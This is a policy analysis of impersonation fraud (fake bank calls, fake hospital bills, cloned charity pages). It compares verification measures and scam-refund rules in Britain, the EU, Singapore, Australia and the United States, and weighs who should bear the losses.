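Some banks now let customers verify a call without calling back. Singapore's major retail banks have begun sending customers an app notification at the start of each call. If someone claims to be from the bank and no notification appears, the customer can hang up. The British bank Monzo shows in its app whether a member of its staff is on the line. Each check takes a few seconds and requires no extra bank staff.

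This could interrupt many frauds at the start. In 94.2% of Singapore's government impersonation cases, the first caller posed as an employee of a bank, phone company or similar firm, then passed the victim to a fake official. But the victim may not have that company's app. People aged 65 and over made up 40.8% of these victims, and some of them won't use banking apps.

Scams that began with a phone call fell by 49.1% in a year, from 3,206 cases to 1,631. The banks' notifications may have contributed, but phone companies also blocked more than 70 million suspected scam calls in the first half of 2026. By then, over 1.3 million subscribers had chosen to block all calls from abroad.

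Singapore's government is trying something similar for its own calls. Its digital ministry, MDDI, plans to give all agencies a common number prefix and a recognisable caller name, and the police were due to start a pilot on 2 November 2026. ScamShield, the government's anti-scam service, gives the police number as 6000 0999.

A well-known number is dangerous if fraudsters can make it appear as their caller ID, so the plan depends on phone companies blocking calls that fake it. This should be easier for one police number, whose genuine calls all come from a known system, than for the numbers of thousands of clinics. Fraudsters will still be able to call on WhatsApp, which is already one of their two main channels for posing as officials.

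### Signed credentials for organisations

A signed credential would let software, instead of a caller, confirm an organisation's identity. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation oversees a worldwide system of identity codes for companies. Its approved issuers can give an organisation a signed digital version of its code, which staff can use to sign documents. So far these credentials have mainly been useful between companies and regulators, and a patient's phone has no ordinary way to show one.

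EU member states are due to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Organisations must register before they can request data through it, and the wallet shows users who is asking before they agree. A fake clinic would probably fail this check, but it could avoid the check by asking for a card number on a web page. The wallet will therefore expose impostors only if patients learn that their clinic never asks for data any other way.

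### When the place to check is fake

Fraudsters also impersonate the organisations that people turn to for help with fraud. The FBI (2025) received more than 100 reports of people posing as its internet crime complaint centre between December 2023 and February 2025. In one version, a fraudster joined online groups for scam victims, pretended to be one of them and recommended "Jaime Quin", supposedly the centre's "Chief Director". Quin claimed to have recovered the victim's money and asked for financial details.

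By September 2025 the FBI was warning of copied complaint sites with altered spellings or different endings. The AI-generated videos of a senior official, which the bureau described in July 2026, sent people to such a copy. The FBI explains how that site differed from the real one:

- Every link except the complaint form returned the visitor to the home page.
- The form had one step, and asked only for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss.
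- It then displayed a reference number and promised that someone would be in touch.

The form collected what a fraudster needs for a follow-up call. Victims would expect that call, and the caller would know how much they had lost and how. Few people who have never filed a complaint would find a short form suspicious.

The FBI says its complaint centre never contacts people by phone, email or social media, but agents from local FBI offices may do so if they need more information. A fraudster can therefore claim to be a local agent. The victim then has to look up the local office and again work out whether the contact details are real.

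The National Crime Prevention Council, which runs the 1799 helpline, warns that scammers impersonate it too. According to a banner on its website, official government links end with .gov.sg, but the council's address ends in .org.sg, so anyone who followed the banner strictly would leave the genuine site.

The check has to begin with something the citizen had before the fraudster made contact, because a fraudster can also copy any new authority brought in to vouch for the last one. The Justice Department recommends saved bookmarks for bank logins. The number on the back of a bank card works the same way, as does a short number that everyone learned from a campaign years ago. Hospitals have an advantage because they meet their patients in person.

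### A one-minute check for a hospital or charity

Ashby County Hospital could set up a check like this:

**1. The line should answer questions about the account.** If it confirms individual messages, a fraudster could copy the reference number of one real bill into thousands of texts, and the line would approve them all. The patient should instead ask, "Do I owe Ashby anything?", because the answer is correct whatever the text contains.

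**2. Patients should be able to pay where they check what they owe.** The hospital's phone line and the patient page on its website should both take payments. Otherwise, someone who hears that she owes $150 may go back and use the link in a fake text.

**3. Keep the call short.** An automated line can run at all hours:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Choose a language | 15 seconds |
| Enter the patient number and date of birth | 25 seconds |
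| Hear the balance | 10 seconds |
| **Total** | **50 seconds** |

The line should give only the amount, since naming a clinic could reveal a diagnosis to a relative. It should also lock after a few wrong entries and let anyone who gets stuck speak to a person.

**4. The recording should be available in the languages patients speak.** It needs only a greeting, some numbers and a few fixed sentences, so a new language takes a translator a few hours. The menu should name each language in that language, so that patients who don't understand English can choose. Patients who ask for a person should get an interpreter.

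5. Ashby should give out the number in person, on appointment cards, discharge papers and a sign at reception. Its texts should refer to "the number on your Ashby card" instead of including the number.

**6. Never call out from it.** Phone companies can then block any call that displays it, where they offer this.

**7. The line should be ready for a surge in calls.** If a fraudster texts thousands of patients, staff should be able to add a warning to the start of the recording within minutes. The line also needs enough capacity to answer the extra calls. FEMA's line left most callers unanswered after the hurricanes, when people needed it most.

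The time and money required are modest. If all 20,000 patients billed in a year called for one minute each, they would spend about 330 hours in total, a tenth of the earlier estimate for ten-minute calls to the billing office. If one in 20 then needed ten minutes with a staff member, at $25 an hour, and the phone system cost $3,000 a year, the hospital would pay about $7,200 a year, or 36 cents a bill.

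A charity has no account to look up for a caller, so its phone line should explain how to donate. A food bank with two employees could do this with a voicemail greeting that spells out its web address and lists what it never does, such as asking for gift cards. It should give the same address to the charity register. A relief fund set up after a flood has no cards printed with its number to hand out, so an established body such as the county should publish the fund's number.

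The hospital can then measure whether the check works:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can patients do it? | Ask 30 patients, including some over 75 and some who speak no English, to check a bill unaided. At least 27 should finish within a minute. |
| Is the answer right? | Staff ring each week with test accounts, in every language. |
| Do patients know about it? | Ask people in the waiting room how they would check a bill. |
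| Does anyone answer? | Track the share of callers who hang up before getting a balance or a person. |
| Do genuine bills get through? | Compare the share paid within 30 days before and after. |
| Does a search find the real page? | Each month, search for the hospital's name with "pay bill" and note any impostor. |

Singapore's police report that 84% of the public recognise "gov.sg", the sender name on the government's text messages. That took a national campaign and a single name for every agency, so a hospital should expect lower recognition in its first year.

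Fraud losses are the hardest result to measure, because one hospital sees too few cases. If one billed patient in 2,000 pays a fake bill each year, Ashby would have about ten victims. A fall to five could easily be chance, and patients may report more fakes once they have a number to call. A regulator could test whether the check reduces fraud by having 20 similar hospitals adopt it while 20 others wait a year. All 40 would ask a sample of patients the same questions about fake bills. If the check halves the fraud, the first group should have about 100 victims and the second about 200, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

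## Who bears the loss under current rules

Some fakes will get past every check. When that happens, the loss may stay with the victim or pass to a bank, a phone company or a platform, depending on the country and how the victim paid.

### Who made the payment

Suppose a patient of Ashby County Hospital gets a fake text about a bill for 5,000 and follows the link. The fraud can end in two ways:

- The page asks for her online banking login and a one-time code. The fraudster logs in as her and sends himself 5,000.
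- The page shows an account number under the hospital's name. She opens her own banking app and sends 5,000 to it.

The same scam text can cause the same loss whether the thief or the victim makes the payment, but most countries treat the first payment as unauthorised and the second as authorised. A payment firm usually has to refund an unauthorised payment, apart from a small share, unless the customer was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. It usually has no duty to refund an authorised payment, because it followed the customer's instructions.

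The UK Supreme Court applied this principle in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* in 2023. Fiona Philipp had sent £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, believing she was helping the financial regulator and the National Crime Agency. The court held that a bank has no general duty to question a clear instruction from its own customer, even if a fraudster has deceived her. She could still argue that Barclays had been too slow to try to recall the money.

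Some payments are hard to classify as authorised or unauthorised. For example, a customer who gives a caller a one-time code has unintentionally helped to make the payment. The Philippine bank described earlier treated such a payment as valid, while US federal regulators regard a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster made it using details that the customer was tricked into giving away. Courts in different EU countries have drawn the line in different places.

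Where no special rule exists, the law protects people least against the most expensive impersonations. A fraudster who steals a login has to get past the bank's security, but one who persuades the victim to "protect" her savings gets her to pass the security checks for him.

### Britain's compulsory refunds

Britain began with a voluntary code in 2019. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that firms which had signed it refunded 68% of their customers' losses to authorised payment scams in 2023, compared with 17% at other firms. Since 7 October 2024, refunds have been compulsory for bank transfers within the country:

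- The victim's payment firm normally has five business days to refund her. It then collects half of the refund from the firm that received the money.
- The compulsory refund stops at £85,000 per claim. More than 99% of refundable claims are smaller than that.
- The victim's firm may keep back up to £100, called the excess.
- The firm can refuse a claim if the victim fell far below a standard of caution. She must take notice of warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the firm's questions and agree to a police report. The firm has to prove gross negligence.
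- Neither the excess nor the standard of caution applies to a customer whose vulnerability made it harder for her to protect herself.
- She must report the scam within 13 months.

The refund doesn't depend on whether the fraudster impersonated a bank, a hospital or anyone else. Small businesses and charities with an income under £1 million can also claim. But the rule doesn't cover card payments, payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges or transfers to an account the victim controls. Philipp would still have no right to a refund today, because she sent her money abroad.

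The £100 excess matters most for small bills. If a fraudster texts a fake £60 parking charge and the victim pays by bank transfer, her payment firm can legally refund nothing. According to Frontier Economics, firms that had signed the old code applied an excess in 53% of cases, and other firms did so in 93%.

### What the British rule achieved

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, commissioned the evaluation from Frontier Economics, a consultancy. The consultancy collected data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of bank transfers, interviewed 25 organisations and surveyed others. It compared scams in the rule's first year, October 2024 to September 2025, with those from April to December 2023, and adjusted for the yearly peak in summer. It left out the months in between because firms already knew the rule was coming.

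| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of scams | Baseline | 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Firms' other costs | Baseline | £44 million to £56 million a year higher |

These figures cover every kind of authorised payment scam, including fake shops and romance fraud. Frontier Economics gives no separate result for impersonation.

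The 21% fall may be consistent with the rise in scam claims that the industry body UK Finance reported in 2025, because UK Finance counts claims when firms close them. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report one, so many of the claims closed in 2025 concern older scams. Frontier Economics counted scams by payment date and included only those reported within six months, which made up 80% of the value before the rule. Its result is therefore weak evidence about investment fraud, but it should be more relevant to fake hospital bills, because the victim finds out when the real hospital asks for its money.

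It is harder to tell whether the refund rule caused the fall, because it applied to every firm on the same day and left no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics looked at whether firms that stood to lose more money under the rule had improved more. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no progress.

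That pattern is good evidence but not conclusive. Firms with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway, and some were catching up with controls that larger banks already had. But interviews support the case for the rule. One firm said the new liability led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and that its losses were then about half what it had forecast. The regulator publishes figures on how each large bank handles scams, but firms told Frontier Economics that these were not a main reason for their investment.

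Firms spent about as much on refunds after the rule as before it. Losses to comparable scams fell by 21%, or £73 million, which implies that they were about £350 million a year before the rule and £275 million after it. Firms refunded 54% of the first sum, about £190 million, and 65% of the second, about £180 million. Victims gained £34 million a year from scams that no longer happened and £39 million from the higher refund rate.

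The costs of prevention, claims handling and reporting rose. Subtracting these increases from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. Frontier Economics made two uncertain adjustments to this figure. It added £18 million for slowly reported scams, which may also have fallen, and subtracted £39 million for the growth in scams that send money abroad. The result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million.

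Frontier Economics still thinks the true benefit is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, and the £39 million is a worst case that assumes the rule caused all the growth abroad. But the calculation also leaves out the time honest customers lose when firms delay or question their payments. The regulator once estimated that cost at £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting it from the first estimate, of £17 million to £29 million, gives a range from a loss of £8 million to a gain of £23 million. In money alone, the rule may have roughly broken even in its first year, though it more clearly reduced the share of the loss that victims bear.

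### Displacement, friction and carelessness

Fraudsters appear to have moved some of their activity to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Reported losses from scam payments sent abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses through crypto exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million. But the crypto losses had been growing since early 2023, and most of them are already in Frontier Economics' total, so they can't simply be counted as offsetting the 21% fall.

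Payment friction increased, mainly for riskier payments such as those to crypto exchanges. Frontier Economics found no sign that people made fewer bank transfers. That is reassuring about the payment system, but it doesn't measure how many customers were questioned about a real bill.

The evidence shows no drop in how careful people are, although critics had predicted that people would stop being careful if they knew the bank would pay. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough, and 0.5% because the customer had invented the scam. Payment Systems Regulator (2026) figures for the 18 months to March 2026 also show 3% of claims rejected for lack of care, falling to 2% in the last quarter.

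But this hardly tests the prediction that refunds make people careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew the refund policy existed, and people can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of. Firms also complained that the standard of caution is hard to apply, so a low rejection rate may partly reflect how hard carelessness is to prove. The regulator should measure this again if awareness grows. Not knowing about the policy also harms victims, only half of whom ask for their money back.

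Officials quote several refund rates for the same policy:

| Refund rate | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 65% | All confirmed scam losses, mostly including those the rule doesn't cover |
| 88% | Money lost in claims that firms accept as refundable, including the excess and sums above the cap |
| 97% | Claims within the scope of the policy, as the Payment Systems Regulator described them when it responded to the evaluation |

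The 65% average is the relevant figure for someone who has just lost money and doesn't yet know whether her case qualifies. Individual firms range from 21% to 94%, though poor record-keeping explains some of the gap. The regulator plans to consult on more consistent treatment before the end of 2026.

Payment firms also object that they pay for frauds that start elsewhere. By the regulator's count, 69% of scams start on online platforms, but these account for only 30% of the money lost. Calls and texts account for 12% of scams and 31% of the money lost. The average scam that starts with a call or text therefore costs about six times as much as one that starts on a platform, but British phone companies pay none of the refund.

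### The EU's refund for fake banks

The EU has agreed a Payment Services Regulation (PSR, the same abbreviation as the British regulator). The European Parliament's economic committee approved it in May 2026, according to the summary of MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). The member states' governments adopted it on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). At the start of November, Parliament still had to hold its final vote, so the regulation was not yet law.

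It will also take time to apply. PwC Legal's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026), which analyses the April text, gives 21 months after entry into force for most rules and 27 months for the duty to check payees' names. Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian agency report on the October vote, gives 18 to 21 months after publication. If the text is published in January 2027, victims can expect the new refund in the second half of 2028.

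A consumer qualifies for the refund if a fraudster deceives her by pretending to be her own payment firm, using a channel that appears to belong to that firm. She must tell the firm and the police without undue delay. The firm then has 15 business days to refund the full amount or justify a refusal, and it must prove any fraud or gross negligence by her.

Impersonating a hospital, charity or tax office doesn't qualify, because the final text covers only fraudsters posing as the payment firm. Parliament's April 2024 version, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 59 Impersonation fraud* (2024), also covered those posing as "any other relevant entity of a public or private nature", which would have included a hospital or tax office.

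Many frauds will be hard to place on one side of this boundary because fraudsters often combine roles. In Singapore, for example, some callers pose as company staff and then pass the victim to a fake official. An EU victim of the same script might get a full refund if the first caller claimed to be from her bank, but nothing if he claimed to be from her phone company.

The patient with the fake hospital bill has two other ways to get her money back, both of which depend on a payment firm's mistake. A firm that fails to monitor payments for fraud will be liable for the resulting loss. Her bank must also compare the name she enters with the name on the receiving account, and refund her if it fails to do so properly. Euro-area banks have had to make this comparison for euro transfers since October 2025, and the regulation extends this requirement.

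Sources differ on what happens after a mismatch. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a press release on the political agreement, says the firm must refuse the payment. PwC Legal describes a warning and mentions consequences for a customer who goes ahead anyway. If customers can override the warning, fraudsters will tell them to expect it and continue.

The regulation also makes online platforms liable if they fail to remove fraudulent content after someone reports it. But the platform owes the money to the payment firm that refunded the victim, not to the victim. If the bank had no duty to refund the hospital's patient, it has nothing to reclaim, and the platform that ignored a report of the fake hospital page pays nothing under this rule.

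Other duties have the same limit. Large platforms and search engines must try to verify that advertisers of financial services have permission to offer them, which should make it harder to buy an advert for a fake bank. This check doesn't cover adverts for a fake passport office or hospital payment page, because they aren't adverts for financial services. Phone companies must act against forged caller numbers, but they don't share the cost of refunds as platforms may. The research institute ECRI (2026) concludes that sharing fraud data between payment firms, another part of the reform, can't replace prevention by the businesses that carry scams to consumers.

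### Singapore's order of payers

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, makes phone companies as well as banks pay for some phishing losses. It applies when a victim follows a link to a fake page, enters her login details, and the fraudster uses them to take her money. The fraudster must have posed as a genuine organisation that serves people in Singapore, and a hospital or tax office would count. Responsibility then passes down a fixed order:

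1. The bank or e-wallet company bears the whole loss if it failed in any of its duties. It must, for example, block high-risk actions for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token, send instant alerts about outgoing payments, and let customers freeze their accounts at any hour.
2. If the bank did everything required, the phone company bears the loss if it failed in one of its own duties. It must accept texts with a sender name only from authorised bulk senders, and filter out texts with known phishing links.
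3. If both did their duty, the customer bears the loss. She can still take the bank to an independent dispute centre.

The order is simple, and each company can know in advance what it must do to avoid paying. But if the companies have done those things, a customer can lose everything even though she did nothing unusual. The bank's duty to watch for fraud also mainly covers accounts with S$50,000 or more that lose over half their balance within a day. A thief who takes S$5,000 from an account holding S$50,000 wouldn't trigger it.

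Singapore's framework excludes payments that victims make themselves, which rules out most of the country's scams. It also excludes thefts that use malware and those in which the victim reads her details to a caller instead of typing them on a fake page. The phone company's duties cover only ordinary texts, so a customer who follows a link in one of the iMessage courier scams can seek compensation only from her bank.

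### Australia's duties from March 2027

Australia's broader Scams Prevention Framework became law in February 2025. From 31 March 2027, banks, phone companies and certain digital platforms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. The worst breaches can lead to penalties of more than A$50 million. The same rules apply whether the scammer impersonates a bank or a hospital, and whether the thief or the victim makes the payment.

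Australia's rules don't promise a refund. The victim must show, or persuade somebody to find, that one of the businesses involved failed in its duty. She will be able to complain about any of them to a single body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, instead of making three separate complaints, and it can divide the loss between them. But the companies will hold the evidence about what a phone company knew or when a platform received a warning.

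Another proposal would make compensation automatic for losses below A$3,000. This makes sense for ordinary fake bills, since disputing a A$200 loss can cost all sides more than A$200. The British excess, by contrast, takes the largest share from the smallest claims. But a sharp threshold would create odd results. A patient who lost A$2,900 would get her money at once, while one who lost A$3,100 would have to prove that a company was at fault.

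Until the duties start, a victim who made the payment herself has little to rely on to recover the money. The Australian securities regulator found in 2023 that customers of the four largest banks bore 96% of scam losses.

### American law

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. If a thief steals her card or login details, she loses at most $50 if she reports it within two business days of finding out, and usually at most $500 if she reports later. She can lose more if she still hasn't reported the theft 60 days after it appears on her statement.

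The Act defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else starts without the customer's authority, so it does not cover a transfer that the customer starts herself, even if a fraudster deceived her. State law governs wire transfers and generally lets the receiving bank rely on the account number even if the name doesn't match. American victims therefore lack the name check that British and euro-area banks must offer.

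Since June 2023, banks on Zelle, the largest American system for instant payments between people, have gone beyond what the law requires by refunding some customers who paid someone posing as a bank, a government agency or an existing service provider. A hospital might count as a service provider. But the refunds depend on a private network's rule, which a patient can't enforce as she could a right in federal law.

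Federal law is stricter towards the impostor. The Federal Trade Commission's Impersonation Rule, in force since April 2024, bans posing as a government body or a business, including a non-profit that provides services. The rule lets the agency ask a federal court to fine impostors and return victims' money. The agency reports 12 actions under the rule and over $70 million in redress.

That is about 4% of the $1.9 billion that people reported losing to government and business imposters in 2025 alone. The rule works only against defendants the agency can find who still have money, so it works better against a company with an office and a bank account than against a gang abroad that texts fake bills from rented numbers. Victims can't use the rule to bring their own claims.

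### A fake hospital bill in five places

Suppose the Ashby patient sends 5,000 in local currency from her own banking app to an account in the same country. She read on the page that the account belongs to the hospital's billing office, and she reports the fraud the next day. She is generally careful and has no special vulnerability.

| Place | What she can claim | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
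| United Kingdom | £4,900 to £5,000, unless her bank proves gross negligence | Her bank and the receiving bank, half each |
| European Union | Nothing for the impersonation; a refund if her bank failed to check the payee's name, and later if a payment firm failed to monitor | Usually the patient |
| Singapore | Nothing under the framework | The patient |
| Australia | No automatic refund; from 31 March 2027, compensation if a bank, phone company or platform failed in its duty | The patient, unless she wins a complaint |
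| United States | Nothing under federal law | The patient, unless her bank chooses to refund her |

Only the British patient can expect a refund without showing that a company did something wrong. If her bank deducts the excess, it and the receiving bank each pay £2,450. Ignoring a warning that the account name didn't match would weaken her claim, but her bank would still have to prove gross negligence.

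If the fraudster had posed as her bank instead of the hospital, the EU regulation would entitle her to all €5,000 once it applies. Her position in the four countries outside the EU would not change. If he had used a stolen login to send the money himself, she would have a good claim for most of it in Britain, the EU, Australia and the United States. In Singapore she could then use the framework, but would recover the money under it only if her bank or phone company had failed in a duty.

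The hospital pays in none of the five, even if its habit of texting payment links made the fake believable. She may still owe the hospital 5,000, because paying an impostor doesn't normally settle a real debt. Nobody compensates the other patients for the time they spent finding out whether their bills were real.

### A card donation to a cloned charity

Suppose instead that someone donates 50 by card on a copy of a charity's website. Her rights depend on how the page used her card, and she can't see that.

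If the fraudster stored the card number and spent 600 elsewhere, he made an unauthorised payment. All five places limit her share of that loss if she reports it promptly and was not grossly negligent:

| Place | Usual limit on the cardholder's share |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £35 |
| European Union | €50 |
| Singapore | S$100, under a banking industry code |
| Australia | Nothing if she clearly didn't contribute to the loss; A$150 in many doubtful cases |
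| United States | $50 on a credit card |

If the fraudster had opened an account with a card processor and charged the donor exactly the £50 she meant to give, the donation would look like an ordinary authorised payment. The British refund rule covers only bank transfers, the Singapore framework excludes payments the victim approves, and the EU's new refund applies only when the fraudster impersonates a payment firm. British law makes credit card companies share responsibility for many purchases above £100, but a £50 gift is too small and isn't a purchase.

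Her best remedy is then a chargeback, in which her bank reverses the payment under the rules of a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The fraudster's bank has to return the money, and if he has already emptied the account, that bank or the card processor usually bears the loss. Both therefore have a reason to check whom they accept as a charity.

Donations don't fit these rules well, because many chargebacks concern goods that never arrived and a donor wasn't expecting any. She would have to argue that the page misrepresented who was collecting the money, ideally with a statement from the real charity that the page wasn't its own. A charity can help by publishing the name that appears on donors' card statements and replying quickly to anyone who asks about a suspicious page.

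Outside Britain, a donor who paid by card is better protected than a patient who sent a bank transfer, because the card networks have a procedure for taking money back. In Britain, bank transfers above £100 are at least as well protected as card payments. A hospital can make one common fake easier to reject by accepting cards and telling patients it will never ask for a transfer to a new account.

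All of these remedies begin with a complaint, though, and someone who gives 50 to a cloned food bank may never learn that anything went wrong. Unless further fraudulent charges on her card alert her, she will probably bear the loss in all five places. The real food bank loses the gift meant for it, and none of these refund rules entitles it to the money.

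## Deciding who should carry the burden

The most influential reason for preferring one of these rules over another comes from the law of accidents. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that society should minimise the harm accidents do plus the cost of preventing them. The law should therefore usually make the least-cost avoider pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the accident most cheaply, even if that party did nothing wrong.

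In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) propose that courts ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The judge doesn't have to decide whether prevention was worthwhile, because a party that always pays for the harm will work that out for itself. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Calabresi also wanted to limit the hardship caused when a loss falls on one person instead of many, and the expense of running the system.

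They describe how a court in Venice applied the idea in 2003, after a schoolgirl fell against the glass wall of a gym. The court made the education authorities pay, partly because they could control the risk and insure against it, while the girl could do little except skip the class. A patient with a fake hospital bill is in a position similar to the girl's. She can't change how the hospital sends its bills or see who opened the account that receives her money.

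### Does liability reduce fraud?

In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore applies the theory to online crime. He sorts the FBI's complaint categories by who usually bears the loss. In 2023, people reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries usually pay, such as card fraud, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which victims usually pay.

The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. A customer whose bank has refunded her may have no loss to report, so the $628 million is probably too low. Investment fraud and fake business invoices make up $7.5 billion of the $11.5 billion, and those crimes would involve large sums under any liability rule. Moore's table also has no line for government impersonation.

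An older comparison he cites is more convincing. American banks had to pay for cash machine fraud, while British banks could often make their customers pay. The two countries had similar machines, but fraud losses per person were higher in Britain.

Moore also describes losing $789.99 to a stranger who had sent him a payment request through PayPal. PayPal closed his dispute after 18 minutes because he had made the payment himself. He argues that PayPal should bear such losses, since it had opened the fraudster's account and delivered the request. A money transfer firm that only hands over cash, without knowing what it is for, has a better excuse.

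### Three difficulties

*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that the least-cost avoider rule can fail when several parties can stop the same fake, because each hopes another will act. Suppose a run of fake texts will cost patients 100,000. The phone company could stop it for 10,000 and the bank for 20,000, but neither knows the other's costs, so each may wait for the other to act.

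| | Phone company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other party fails to stop the fraud | 30% | 40% |
| Chance that a court then names this party as the cheapest avoider | 30% | 40% |
| Expected liability | 9,000 | 16,000 |
| Cost of acting | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Both parties save money by doing nothing, and the patients lose 100,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa propose fining each party that skips its precaution, whether or not anyone loses money. If victims' own precautions matter too, they would add insurance to cover the victims' losses. Their model assumes an ideal regulator that knows roughly what precautions cost and is free from industry influence.

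Other precautions work only in combination. A register of sender names, for example, is of little use unless hospitals sign up and phone companies check it. In such cases, it makes no sense to look for a single cheapest avoider.

Because the fraudster is out of reach, any rule makes somebody else pay for the crime. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, objects that Calabresi taught lawyers to see accidents as costs when some of them are wrongs. He adds that Calabresi never made clear whether fairness limits the search for the lowest cost or is one more goal to weigh against it. The distinction matters when the citizen is the cheapest avoider. A two-minute call might have saved a widow's 5,000, but many people would still think it unfair to leave her with the loss.

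When fakes were crude, a careful reader could reject many of them at a glance. That is no longer a safe assumption, so it has become harder for citizens to avoid fraud. Because AI changes who can most easily prevent fraud, any allocation of the burden needs a review date.

### Five questions for each party

*Authorised Payment Fraud*, a 2026 guide by Jones, Kraft and Subramaniam of the British security think tank RUSI, recommends that governments find out who holds the relevant data and who can act on it. The guide doesn't judge how well individual measures work or what they cost, so an official needs to ask more:

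1. What can this party see?
2. What would prevention cost it, including any genuine messages or payments it would stop by mistake?
3. Would it act without liability?
4. Who ends up paying, once it has passed on its costs?
5. Who is excluded?

| Option | Sees | Cost of prevention | Acts without liability? | Ends up paying | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen vigilance | Her own dealings with the institution | Minutes per contact | Yes, but unevenly | Everyone who gets messages | People who can't make the check |
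| Institutions authenticate | What it sent, and through whom | A few thousand, mostly once | Often not | Patients, donors, taxpayers | Bodies with no IT staff |
| Duties on intermediaries | The sender's account and traffic | Low per message | Partly | Subscribers and advertisers | Genuine senders blocked by mistake |
| Refunds by payment firms | The payment and the accounts | Moderate | Some firms do | Bank customers | Victims who paid by other means |
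| Public shared services | Reports from many victims | Mostly fixed | Depends on the budget | Taxpayers | People who don't know the service |
| Duties on AI developers | Requests on their own systems | Moderate | Partly | AI users | Honest users refused |

The answers lead to a choice in four steps:

- If only one party can take a precaution, require it to do so. If two must act together, bind both from the same date.
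- If several parties could stop the same fake, require the cheapest one or two to act, and fine them for not doing so even if nobody lost money.
- Decide separately who refunds the remaining losses. It should be a party that can spread them widely without shutting people out.
- Ask the questions again every two years or so, or sooner if fraudsters change their methods.

### Citizens and institutions

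Government agencies rely heavily on citizen vigilance. Bagdoyan reports that all 13 American agencies the GAO interviewed do some preventive work, such as consumer education. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, also wants education programmes, along with cooperation between companies. Vigilance works on any channel, including WhatsApp calls that regulators cannot see.

The main objection to asking the public to check everything is that the time spent can be worth more than the losses prevented. *Disrupting the scammer lifecycle* (Tijani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adds another. It models scams as an epidemic, using Canadian fraud reports, and finds that their spread depends overwhelmingly on how many scammers start, quit or get arrested, and much less on how susceptible victims are. This result depends on the model's equations as well as its data, so it is a reason not to rely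 on vigilance alone, but it doesn't count against quick rules such as never moving money to "protect" it.

The case for placing a duty on institutions is that only the hospital, for example, can stop texting payment links, and it has little reason to do so while its patients bear the losses. Regulators have already imposed such duties on government bodies, as with the American order on federal email. Australia's draft code on scams would also require banks, phone companies and large platforms to tell customers which channels are official, watch the internet for impersonators and ask for fakes to be removed, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). The code would not cover hospitals or charities.

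Ofcom objected that a compulsory sender register would burden small businesses. That objection applies here too, but a large hospital can't plausibly make it. A regulator could start with hospitals and agencies above a certain size, and require any that still text payment links to cancel the debt of a patient who paid a scammer through a convincing fake. That would be a harsh penalty for a hospital that had done everything else right, but the hospital could avoid it by no longer texting payment links.

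### Phone companies and platforms

Payment firms are the strongest supporters of duties on intermediaries. The Payments Association, their trade body, calls for compulsory standards for platforms, with penalties, in *The new origin of APP fraud* (2026). The consumer group Which? also wants platforms to be held accountable for scams, as Ramsey explains in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

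For fake bills, phone companies are a more important intermediary than platforms, because they can see one customer sending the same text to thousands of people. Most authorised payment scams in Britain begin on platforms, but that matters less for a fake hospital because many of those scams involve goods that never arrive, and banks rely mostly on victims to tell them where a scam began.

Phone companies may already be under indirect pressure to act. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) examined texts that British phone users had reported as spam, and narrowed over a million reports from four months of 2024 to 213,000 scam texts. Most of these had no link. The researchers suspect that phone companies have become good at blocking links, partly because banks that must refund victims press them to. This is a hypothesis, since the reports include only texts that got through. Some fraudsters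 had switched to asking people to call a number, which is harder to filter.

Platforms can reply that they see only part of each fraud and can't read encrypted messages, though Australia's draft code wouldn't require them to decrypt anything. The more serious risk is that companies facing large fines will block too much. The draft would require banks and platforms to reverse action against anything that turns out not to be a scam, but it exempts phone companies. A clinic whose reminders are blocked by mistake would need the same protection, with the block reversed within a day or so.

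### Refunds by payment firms

Which? made the case for refunds in a formal complaint to the regulator in 2016, arguing that fraudsters need bank accounts and that banks would protect customers better if they faced different incentives. The British results broadly support this, though they can't prove it. Refunds also let millions of customers share a loss that could ruin one person, which no filter can do.

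Banks predicted that customers would become careless and that firms would leave the market. Ramsey replies that the official evaluation found no sign of either, though it hardly tested whether customers became careless. Frontier Economics found that refund costs either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue at most firms, but rose by 2.6% of revenue at one. A small firm in that position might stop serving customers it considers risky, including some of the people who most need an account.

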